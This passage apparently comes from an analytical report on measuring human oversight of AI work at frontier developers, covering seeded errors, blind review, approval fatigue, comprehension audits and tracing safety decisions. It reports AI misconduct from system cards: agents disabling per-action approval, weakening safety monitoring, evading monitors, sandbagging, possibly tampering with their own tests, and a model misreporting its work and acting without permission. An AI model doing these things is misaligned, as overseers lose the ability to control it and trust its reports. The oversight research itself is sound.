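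In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond the compulsory check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own work. Often these steps could not have exposed the flaw. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have produced an obviously wrong balance. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the flaw but didn't recognise it. People who solved the problem spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't, which is some support for tracking review time as well.

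Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden flaws when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they caught 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive. If the effect is real, the catch rate in the formula depends on the error rate. A better AI produces longer runs of correct work, so its reviewers would catch a smaller share of its errors. The mixed case in the table would then be the normal one.

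The catch rate at a frontier developer could be higher. The seven participants who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the flaws, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. The study used a controlled agent that made planned mistakes, so it doesn't measure how often people miss the mistakes of current models.

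Anthropic has run a larger test with its own product, Claude Code. The tool used to ask permission before most actions, and users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To measure it, Anthropic slipped a dangerous command among the routine requests shown to 1,053 testers. The website Hyrax reports that only 143 of them, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

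The seeded command showed that people would have approved most harmful requests, so the 3% override rate is not reassuring, even though most of the requests were probably harmless. The same users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, perhaps because they read plans but approve single commands without reading them, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

The comparison may somewhat understate how well human reviewers do, because Anthropic published it in support of making the classifier the default and because testers have less to lose than engineers working on their own systems. The error would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Handing approval to the classifier does increase deference, but a developer would find it hard to defend keeping reviewers who miss six in seven dangerous commands when the classifier misses one in nine.

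### Telling better AI from weaker checking

A developer that knows only its override rate can't tell why that rate has fallen. It can learn more by measuring how often reviewers catch the AI's errors, by having someone repeat the review, or by tracking outputs after people approve them.

Seeded errors are known mistakes that someone places among the real work to measure how many the reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers override 2% of the AI's outputs, are right every time, and catch 4 of 20 seeded errors. Their catch rate is about 20%, so about 10% of the outputs must be wrong (2% divided by 20%), and 8% get through unnoticed. If they catch 16 of the 20, only about 2.5% of outputs are wrong and 0.5% get through. Twenty seeded errors are enough to separate these two cases, because with a cutoff of ten, a team with either catch rate would be mistaken for the other less than 1% of the time. Finer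 distinctions need more seeded errors. Even with 50, a team that catches 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 28% to 54%.

If reviewers sometimes overrule correct outputs, the developer first has to recheck a sample of the overrides and count only the justified ones. It also needs a list of the seeded errors, so that it can remove any that reviewers miss before the errors do damage.

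The catch rate depends heavily on which errors are chosen. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of flaws that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and a company could get almost any catch rate it wanted by choosing the right mistakes. Real AI mistakes that reviewers at first overlooked are probably the best source, though they exclude mistakes that no one has ever noticed.

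Reviewers may also behave differently once they know about the test. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of flaws they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, and one participant said they had begun to suspect a trap. The measured catch rate therefore overstates the share of flaws reviewers catch in ordinary work. But a company might want its reviewers to expect traps, and could run the tests permanently for that reason.

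Developers can test automated monitoring systems along similar lines, but such a test measures the monitor's catch rate and not that of the staff.

In a **blind second review**, a second person reviews the same outputs without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the AI's verdict. The blinding is important because the flight crews did no better in pairs than alone when both members could see the machine's recommendation. In the case of the researcher who receives reports on deception tests, a colleague would read a sample of the transcripts and write down a view before opening the AI's report.

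Comparing the two reviews gives an estimate of how many errors both people missed. Suppose the first reviewer overrules 10 of 500 outputs, the second finds 20 errors in the same 500, and four errors appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught four of the 20 errors the second found, which suggests a catch rate of 20%. If that rate holds for all errors, the 10 she caught are a fifth of the total, so there are about 50. Together the reviewers found 26 different errors, which leaves about 24 that neither saw. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking and releasing some and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

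The calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently, but both will tend to catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. Unlike seeding, though, this method uses the AI's real mistakes instead of invented ones.

**Defect retrospectives.** A company can also wait and see which approved outputs turn out to be wrong. Chan and colleagues set out how to do this in their Metric 9. For a random selection of AI-produced code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how someone monitored a training run, the company would record:

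- whether a person reviewed the output, in what way, and how much AI helped with the review
- what defects it had and how serious they were
- whether people found each defect during review, between review and production, or after production.

Besides comparing defect rates between levels of review, it would report how long the defects took to come to light.

Reviewers might find 30 defects in one quarter's outputs and 10 more might surface within the next six months, which means the reviewers caught at most 75%. In a later quarter with the same number of outputs, they might find only 12, so the override rate would have fallen by more than half. If four more surface within six months, the reviewers again caught at most 75%, and the AI has probably improved. If 18 more surface, the reviewers caught at most 40%, and most of the apparent improvement came from weaker checking.

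The six-month limit has to be the same for both quarters, because recent work has had less time to go wrong. Comparisons between levels of review can also mislead, because a sensible company gives its riskiest changes to its most careful reviewers, and those changes might still have more defects than trivial ones that nobody read. Randomly assigning some outputs to careful review would solve this. Chan and colleagues point out that a company's tests and monitoring may be better at exposing human errors than AI errors.

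They also expect more disagreement about defects in research than in code. A mistake that makes a model look safer, such as a deception test that is too easy to pass, may never be noticed. Retrospectives are therefore probably the most trustworthy of these methods for code, but for safety analyses a developer would have to rely mainly on seeded errors and blind review. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives results from such tests alongside its intervention figures.

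## Can staff reconstruct the reasoning behind a safety decision?

Seeded errors and blind second reviews measure whether reviewers catch individual mistakes. A safety decision also needs somebody who understands the whole argument for it. Suppose the researcher who receives the deception reports signs off on a release, and a colleague later asks her why the company believed the model was safe. If she can only read out the summary of the AI's report, she approved the release without overseeing it, because she couldn't tell a sound argument from a plausible bad one and would have accepted either.

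Regulation mostly leaves open whether staff must be able to reconstruct the reasoning behind a safety decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand what those systems can and can't do, but as Bodkin and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify how much they have to understand. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) warns that oversight that ignores people's competence produces "compliance theater".

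### What a reconstruction contains

Staff can reconstruct a decision if they can rebuild the argument for it without having an AI system supply the argument. If the decision rested on a finding that the model doesn't deceive users, they should be able to explain:

- what exactly they concluded, since "the model lied in under 1% of our test conversations" is a much narrower claim than "the model is honest"
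- the evidence, including who or what wrote the conversations, how the grading worked and what the worst transcripts looked like
- the alternatives they rejected, both other explanations (perhaps the model recognised the test and behaved well because of it) and other decisions, such as a limited release
- the known ways in which the evidence could mislead, for instance a grader that overlooks lies of omission.

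Staff also have to show that they understood all this when they made the decision, which is hard to prove afterward. Ankolekar (2026), writing about AI in medicine, observes that when a clinician has already deferred to an algorithm, her explanation may only reflect the algorithm's conclusion. Similarly, a researcher who read the AI's summary just before being questioned can sound as convincing as one who understood the reasoning at the time. Dated notes and decision logs help, but an AI system may have written those too. Follow-up questions about things the summary leaves out are a better test.

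Staff may be able to reconstruct the reasoning behind a decision even if no one person knows all of it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes a team's collective understanding as an ability to combine what different members know, find the right expertise and examine disagreements. On this view, complete documentation isn't enough unless people can use it. However, if five people each understand a different fifth of a safety argument, they could all miss a contradiction between two of the parts. Someone, preferably the person who approves the decision, has to know how the parts fit together.

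### The minimum-understanding threshold

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", which is the least understanding of a task that a person must keep for her oversight to remain meaningful. She needs three abilities:

- *Verification*: she can find unsupported steps and contradictions in an output that reads well.
- *Reconstruction*: she can rebuild the assumptions, dependencies and trade-offs under time pressure, without an automated summary.
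- *Boundary awareness*: she can recognise when evidence is missing and the work should stop or go to someone else.

Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a researcher might be very good at spotting statistical errors in a deception report but fail to realise that the tests never covered the way customers will use the model. Lin and colleagues call oversight below the threshold "empty oversight", because the person can still click "approve" but can no longer govern the system.

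Losing the ability to reconstruct the reasoning differs from automation bias, which concerns how people behave when they make a decision. Someone may check the AI's work conscientiously today while slowly becoming less able to do so. Another person may accept an output without checking it, even though they could reconstruct the reasoning if a problem arose. The second person has still deferred by the working test, so understanding is necessary for oversight but doesn't guarantee it.

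Lin and colleagues leave each field to set its own threshold. For software engineers, they suggest unaided exercises such as diagnosing a planted bug or tracing the causes of a past incident. They argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly at the threshold instead of declining gradually. In routine work the AI makes up for what people no longer know, so nobody notices the loss until an unusual failure requires that knowledge. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of such a collapse. If oversight declines gradually, testing people's understanding is still useful, but any pass mark is a judgement about acceptable risk.

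Lin and colleagues argue that human understanding is still necessary as AI improves. When failures are rarer, people get less practice at handling them, and the failures that remain may still be serious. This matters more for safety assessments than for compilers, whose failures people usually notice.

### Does working with AI erode understanding?

The original argument comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about operators of industrial processes. When a company automates a plant, it often leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over if something goes wrong. Diagnosing a fault takes cognitive skill and taking control takes manual skill, and Bainbridge notes that physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator brings the process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around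 the target. The operator therefore has the least practice at the hardest part of the job. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's point that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by removing the easy ones.

The easy parts of an alignment researcher's job might be reading ordinary transcripts and fixing broken experiments, but this work also teaches her what normal results look like. Some of the staff Anthropic (2025) interviewed feared losing the skills they need to supervise Claude.

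In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment on a related question. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and the concepts behind the library.

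The group with AI scored about 50% and the group without it about 65%. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations, *p* = 0.01), or roughly 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. The AI users finished around two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39).

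The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which is bad for oversight because a reviewer's main job is to find what is wrong. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The group without AI did better on average at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience.

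Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write all their code and averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked how it worked, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the questions may not have caused the higher scores. *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment on note-taking. Students understood the material least when AI took the notes for them, although they found that version the easiest to use. They understood more when the AI left them more of the work.

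The Trio experiment is stronger evidence that people fail to learn a new system than that they lose existing skills. It tested participants within minutes of the task, so it doesn't show what they would know after a year on the job. But failing to learn may be the bigger problem at an AI developer, where staff keep building new tests and training methods. An engineer who has an agent build one of these may never understand it. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with agents than with their chat assistant, since people using agents spend less time thinking about what to ask.

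### How a comprehension audit works

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed measuring such understanding directly through comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of work would explain it to independent auditors in an oral examination. If they couldn't, the developer would have to pause releases that depend on the work. The simplest indicator to compute from these audits is the failure rate, the share of randomly selected pieces of work whose teams fail.

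**Selecting the work.** Auditors examine a *contribution*, which is a unit of research or engineering that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or a completed experiment and its conclusions. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much an AI system did. Auditors choose some contributions because they are important or show warning signs, such as a drop in review comments, and choose others at random. They should report the two groups separately, because picking suspicious cases raises the measured failure rate.

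The auditors read the code, results and decision records before telling the team anything. They then schedule a meeting soon enough that the team doesn't have time to learn what it didn't already know. If the meeting is delayed, the work goes on hold until it takes place.

Staff could still cram, because a bright engineer can learn a lot about an unfamiliar system in two days and Bodkin and colleagues don't say exactly how short the notice should be. They rely on auditors to look for evidence of understanding from the time of the decision and to ask unplanned follow-up questions. Contributors also have to disclose which answers rely on things they learned later. These precautions would probably expose someone who had memorised a summary, but an engineer who had mastered the system over a weekend would be much harder to spot.

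**Questions without AI help.** The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it fails and what changed during development. Somebody has to enforce the ban. In a pilot of the Trio experiment, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, as did about 25% in a second pilot with stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

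**Three depths of understanding.** Different people may answer different questions, as long as somebody can explain each important aspect. The required depth varies:

| Depth | What it covers | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and the research process | Thorough answers to detailed questions |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of the results | Good knowledge and evidence of proper care |
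| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

The last row addresses the objection that nobody fully understands neural networks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every frontier developer has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing, so it would be absurd to fail an engineer for not knowing. She can still explain which tests her team ran and why. But a safety decision is a prediction about how a model will behave, and a team could pass the audit without knowing why the model did well on the tests. The auditors can at least find out whether the team was aware that it didn't know and allowed for that.

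The middle row is a larger problem for safety decisions. Bodkin and colleagues designed these tiers for research and engineering in general, and the tiers require less depth on the results than on the software. But when staff decide whether a model is safe to release, their argument usually depends mainly on the results. A developer that adapts the audit to safety decisions should require deep understanding of the results too.

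**Grades and appeal.** A team can pass, fail, or pass on condition that it repairs a gap by a deadline. One critical gap is enough to fail. The team can appeal to a review board, which should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, since a new meeting would give people more time to prepare. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

After a failure, the developer has to stop releasing any system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. If an expert on an important system leaves, the people still building on it get some time to regain the missing knowledge. Bodkin and colleagues consider two months reasonable.

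### A team that understood its design but not its code

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case, which Anthropic's Claude Fable drafted and they edited. A team of five has built a system that tries many ways of fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). The system scores each run on accuracy, whether old abilities still work and a safety filter, then combines the scores into one number. It automatically sends the best model to a queue that other teams use. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the software.

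The team lead explains the design well. He says the team uses a single combined score because separate pass marks for each measure had held up too many runs. An auditor then asks what happens if a run stops early. The lead says the system leaves it out of the ranking, and the auditor asks to see where the code does this. A colleague looks through the code and finds that the software keeps these runs in the ranking and fills in any missing measurement with the median score of the completed runs.

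A model whose run crashed before the safety check would therefore get an average safety score without taking the check, and might rank above models that completed every test. The auditor asks whether this has ever happened, and nobody knows. The team passes on design but fails on software behaviour, so it fails overall. Before the system can promote models again, the team has to find out whether it promoted any model with an incomplete run, correct the scoring, and show that they now understand how the scoring works.

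The usual process measures had looked healthy: the automated tests passed, people had reviewed every change, and reviews took a normal amount of time. The paper's claim that every process metric was fine isn't quite right, because the auditors picked this team after its output tripled while review comments per line fell. That warning sign led them to the team, but they needed two follow-up questions to find the fault. An auditor with a fixed list of questions about the design would have passed the team.

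In a second fictional case, an engineer repeats a benchmark test after one score swings by six points. The new result looks normal, so he reports it and drops the first. When the auditor presses him, he admits that he can't justify treating the first run as an outlier. He passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because he understands what he did. Bodkin and colleagues separate understanding from scientific judgement so that staff have less reason to hide mistakes. A passed audit therefore means that a person knew enough to question the decision, not that the decision was right.

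### How many audits are enough?

Suppose that a share *p* of all contributions would fail an audit. One chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, *n* contributions all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditors find at least one failure in every other case, so:

**chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

At a failure rate of 10%, the chance that 22 audits all pass is 0.9^22, or about 10%, which leaves a 90% chance of finding a failure. At a failure rate of 25%, the chance that 17 audits all pass is 0.75^17, which is under 1%, so the auditors have a 99% chance of finding one. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers of audits:

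| True failure rate | 50% chance of a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The calculation assumes that auditors choose contributions at random and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The second assumption is doubtful, because a team that has stopped reading its agents' code has probably stopped for all its projects. In an extreme case, 22 audits cover two contributions from each of 11 teams, and each team either passes both or fails both. The developer then has only 11 independent results, and its chance of finding a failure drops from 90% to 69%. Spreading the audits over as many teams as possible reduces this problem.

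The formula is also correct only if auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they notice only half, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 5%, and 22 audits have a 68% chance of finding at least one failure. Bringing that chance back to 90% would take 45 audits.

One failure shows that a developer has a problem, but estimating how large the problem is takes more audits. If all 22 teams pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 13% (at 95% confidence). Detecting a trend is harder still. Suppose a developer finds two failures in 22 audits one quarter and five in 22 the next. Even if the true failure rate had not changed, five or more of the seven failures would fall in the second quarter about one time in five. Bodkin and colleagues therefore also want auditors to count minor gaps in teams that pass, because these should be more common and so reveal a trend sooner.

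Sampling matters less for the largest decisions. A developer that makes ten major release decisions a year could audit every one and randomly sample the thousands of smaller decisions.

### Blame and independence

A comprehension audit could turn into a search for someone to blame. If a company gives an engineer more AI-written work than anyone could follow, it looks like her fault when she can't explain it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the demands of overseeing agents often exceed people's ability to keep up. Lin and colleagues conclude that responsibility should match a person's ability to verify and intervene. If a job makes understanding impossible, the people who designed the job should be held responsible.

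Bodkin and colleagues propose that a failed audit must not lead to discipline or count in anyone's performance review, and that an executive, not the engineer, must see that the problem gets fixed. These rules are sensible, although coworkers will still know whose project delayed the release. Bodkin and colleagues also expect staff to learn their systems better if they know an audit may come. Staff might, but imposed accountability made no significant difference in the study of pilots, which is a reason not to count on it.

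The auditors are also under pressure. Internal auditors may want to please managers who have a release date to meet, and external auditors may depend on the developer for income or continued access. There are few frontier developers, so losing one as a client would hurt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features standard in more established industries. Bodkin and colleagues suggest rotating auditors and having a separate board supervise them, and they consider mandatory audits by a firm the developer doesn't choose the strongest protection. If audits are voluntary, a developer could end them after a few unwelcome results.

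Auditors could also start deferring to AI. They have a lot of code and documentation to read before each meeting, and the proposal allows them to use AI for this. An auditor who relied on an AI-written briefing might ask only the questions it suggested and miss the same things as the team. Bodkin and colleagues require auditors to base their grades on their own understanding and want the review board to watch for overreliance, but they don't propose auditing the auditors in the same way.

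### No developer has tried it yet

Other industries test whether people understand the systems they run. Nuclear plant operators, for example, must pass licensing exams. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes continued AI development depend on such a test. When they published their proposal for comprehension audits, no developer had piloted them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would make the audits possible, but neither has promised to test what staff understand.

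Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits without a binding pause. Two external auditors would work full-time for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total. The developer's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting the time to train the auditors and set up their access. The auditors would grade each team separately before comparing grades, and the pilot would succeed on this point if they agreed at least 90% of the time.

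If nearly every team passed, a developer couldn't tell from the pilot whether staff understood their work well or the examination was too easy. It could find out by also examining a few capable engineers who hadn't worked on the contribution but had two days to read up on it, without telling the auditors which teams had done the work. If the outsiders passed as often as the people who did the work, a pass would be poor evidence that those people had understood it at the time.

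## Which safety judgments rest on a model's verdict?

Most alignment work leads up to a few judgments: whether a model deceives people, whether the test for deception is valid, and whether the company may use or release the model. An engineer may be able to explain every part of a release decision and still have taken its central finding from a model. Code review records show little about how people reached these judgments. To find out how far the judgments depend on AI, an investigator has to start from a decision and trace the evidence behind it.

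### Tracing one decision

Suppose the researcher who tests for deception recommends releasing a new model. A colleague lists the findings behind her recommendation and asks where each one came from. Either a person found it, a model found it and a person checked it, or a model found it and people accepted it without checking. A finding counts as checked only if somebody looked at material that could have contradicted the model, such as the transcripts, and not just the model's summary of them.

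| Finding | Where it came from | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the lies that customers are likely to meet | An agent proposed the scenarios. The researcher compared them with past complaints and added three | Model, checked |
| The model lied in 18 of 2,000 conversations | A grading model scored all 2,000. She regraded a random 100 without seeing its scores | Model, checked |
| The 18 lies were minor | She read all 18 | Person |
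| The model didn't behave well just because it recognised the test | A second model searched the reasoning for signs of suspicion and reported none | Model, accepted |
| The company's monitor would catch a serious lie after release | A colleague fed it 50 invented lies and counted the alerts | Person |

People accepted only one of the five findings unchecked, but if that finding is wrong, the 18 lies in 2,000 conversations are weak evidence of how the model will treat customers, and rereading them won't help. A better measure than the number of unchecked findings is the share of safety decisions that would have gone differently if people had known that a model's unchecked verdict was wrong. If a developer makes 12 safety decisions in a quarter and five of them depend on such a verdict, the share is 42%.

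Whether a decision depended on a model's verdict is partly a matter of opinion. Staff should write down beforehand which findings would change their minds, because afterward it is easy to say they would have made the same decision without any particular finding.

The strength of a check also depends on how many conversations the researcher reads, so the trace should record that number. Even if she agrees with the grading model on all 100 conversations, the model's true error rate could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), more than three times the 0.9% rate of lying it measured.

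### Asking staff what the AI contributed

A full trace takes time, so a developer might do it for only a few decisions. Chan and colleagues propose a quicker measure, Metric 7, which surveys researchers about high-stakes decisions such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or deploying a model. For each decision, staff would tick whether an AI system:

- proposed the options that people chose from
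- supplied analysis that informed the decision
- drafted the memo or other documents
- made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes
- raised a risk that changed the decision.

Survey respondents would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe what human oversight it had. Chan and colleagues suggest adding the survey to existing approval forms, such as the sign-off for a training run.

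A person might read all the evidence before adopting a recommendation unchanged, even though that sounds most like deference. Whoever drafts the memo chooses which results the executives see, so the task is more than clerical. The answers are therefore hard to interpret without the question about oversight.

Staff may also understate the AI's part to protect their reputations. An engineer about to sign off on a training run gains little by reporting that an AI's analysis was crucial and that she didn't check it. Companies have a similar incentive if they fear government intervention. Some staff won't know the answer. For example, a manager may receive a colleague's slides without learning that an agent produced the numbers. Comparing a sample of answers with the agents' logs would expose some of these errors.

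The survey doesn't measure whether the decisions were good. Chan and colleagues suggest reading it alongside the defect rate of AI outputs, since it would be worrying if both rose together. Because the answers reveal a company's strategy, they recommend that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

### Which actions need no human approval?

Metric 14 lists the actions that AI systems may take, such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data, and the human approval each one requires. The company records the default rule for each action and any notable exceptions. Chan and colleagues rate this among the easier metrics to collect, because a company that runs agents has already had to decide what they may do. A developer could track change over time by counting each quarter how many of a fixed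 set of 50 actions need no approval.

The written rules may not match what happens. Staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them, as most of Anthropic's testers did with the planted command. Agents can also loosen the rules themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on that model's safety tests, describes several simulated examples. In one, a user asked the model to set up an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. The model enabled every action the helper could take across its connected chat, code and task systems, and switched off approval for individual actions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

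Even an accurate list covers only what an AI is allowed to do, and an AI can settle a question without doing anything that needs permission. If an executive bases a release on a report that a model wrote, the list will still correctly show that only people can release models. Metric 14 also doesn't measure reliability, and a long list of unsupervised actions is less worrying if the AI rarely gets them wrong.

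### Where models grade and monitor other models

Developers already use models throughout their safety tests. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 included automated audits of thousands of transcripts. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, an AI grader searched 1,000 test transcripts for *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below one's ability). According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of that model's system card, people then reviewed 20 flagged transcripts and found one possible case. In a trace, those 20 count as checked and the other 980 as accepted, unless somebody also read a sample of the 980.

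OpenAI used models at nearly every stage of one test of GPT-6 Astra. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, take the next turn in each. A language model simulated the software tools that the two models called, and Sol compared the simulated sessions with the originals to judge how realistic they were. An automated monitor then rated each turn for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. It gave Astra 34 flags and Sol 73 at level 3 or above, which covers actions such as deleting cloud data without asking.

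People could not have done this by hand, because reading both sets at ten minutes a session would take about 18,000 hours. Someone who read 500 of Astra's sessions would have about a one in four chance of seeing any action as serious as those 34. Using models as graders can therefore improve a safety decision even though it increases deference.

However, the comparison is fair only if the monitor detects the same share of each model's bad actions. OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor detected 80% of Sol's serious actions but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 and 85, and most of the improvement would disappear.

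Those catch rates are invented, and OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. Astra also did better on a direct measure of behavior. On very hard hacking tasks, Sol attacked a decoy server in 55% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra is probably better behaved than Sol, but the size of the improvement is much less certain than the counts of 34 and 73 suggest.

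Looking for missed cases by hand would be slow. If the monitor missed as many serious actions as it flagged, a person would have to read about 4,800 unflagged sessions to have a 95% chance of finding a missed one. Planting artificial cases takes less work, and OpenAI does this to check that its monitor works.

The judgment that the simulation was realistic also came from a model. Sol mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra may be better than Sol at spotting a simulation, since its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags.

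Outside evaluators rely on models too. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its assigned task, other language models simulated all the tools. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version and found low rates of misbehaviour. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. Here people examined a reassuring result and decided not to rely on it, which is what one would hope to find when tracing a safety judgment.

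### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledges using the model extensively, under time pressure, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems. A misaligned model could use this access to influence the tests meant to measure it. Anthropic warns that as models improve and deadlines stay tight, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand", so a developer could come to defer to its model without deciding to.

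Anthropic thinks the risk was not significant this time because its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent aims of its own, and because it found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because a model that had tampered with the tests could also have removed the evidence. It is not fully circular, because Anthropic also drew on outside testers, trial use by its staff and studies of the model's internal activity.

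An honest mistake is probably a bigger danger than sabotage. If a test keeps crashing on its hardest cases, a model might "fix" it by skipping them, which would raise the score without any intent to deceive. A developer could guard against both problems by having a person review every change a model makes to its own tests, or by rerunning the most important tests on a copy of the code from before the model had access. Anthropic says it is developing mitigations but doesn't describe them in its account of the problem.

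The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, credits Anthropic for publishing this much detail but argues that transparency can't replace oversight and calls for independent evaluators with real authority.

Readers can't tell any of this from the names on the final decision. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities and a separate team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, then decided which safeguards the model needed. This is a serious process with people at every step, but the people at the later steps could catch an error in the test code only if somebody went back to the code.

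### A human judgment can also be thin

One important finding about Opus 4.6 came from people rather than a model, though it was weak for other reasons. Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The automated tests could no longer rule this out, because the model had passed most of their thresholds. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

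METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey could not support this conclusion. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been the same as if they had all put it at 0.1%.

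Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. Eleven people had therefore said no at once, four after a follow-up, and one had never directly answered. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But following up only with people who gave alarming answers can only reduce the number of such answers. The survey's title also named the safety level at stake, and a heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

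METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. In a separate review of the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, METR (2026) was also more confident because the model had been public for weeks without a major incident. Public use provided good evidence about the model, but too late to catch a mistake in the decision to release it.

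In a trace, the survey would get the best mark, because people supplied the answer. The marks show who produced a finding, not how good it is, so each one needs a note on the strength of the evidence. METR recommends surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally and including an answer option such as "below 1%". These improvements will matter more if Anthropic is right that future assessments may have to rely more on expert judgment as models become too capable for the tests.

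### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. According to the Wall Street Journal account that Mint published as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, researchers raised concerns during internal testing before the company decided not to launch.

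This is strong evidence that OpenAI's staff don't simply approve whatever is ready without scrutiny. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, and the company had planned to launch it in October. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome.

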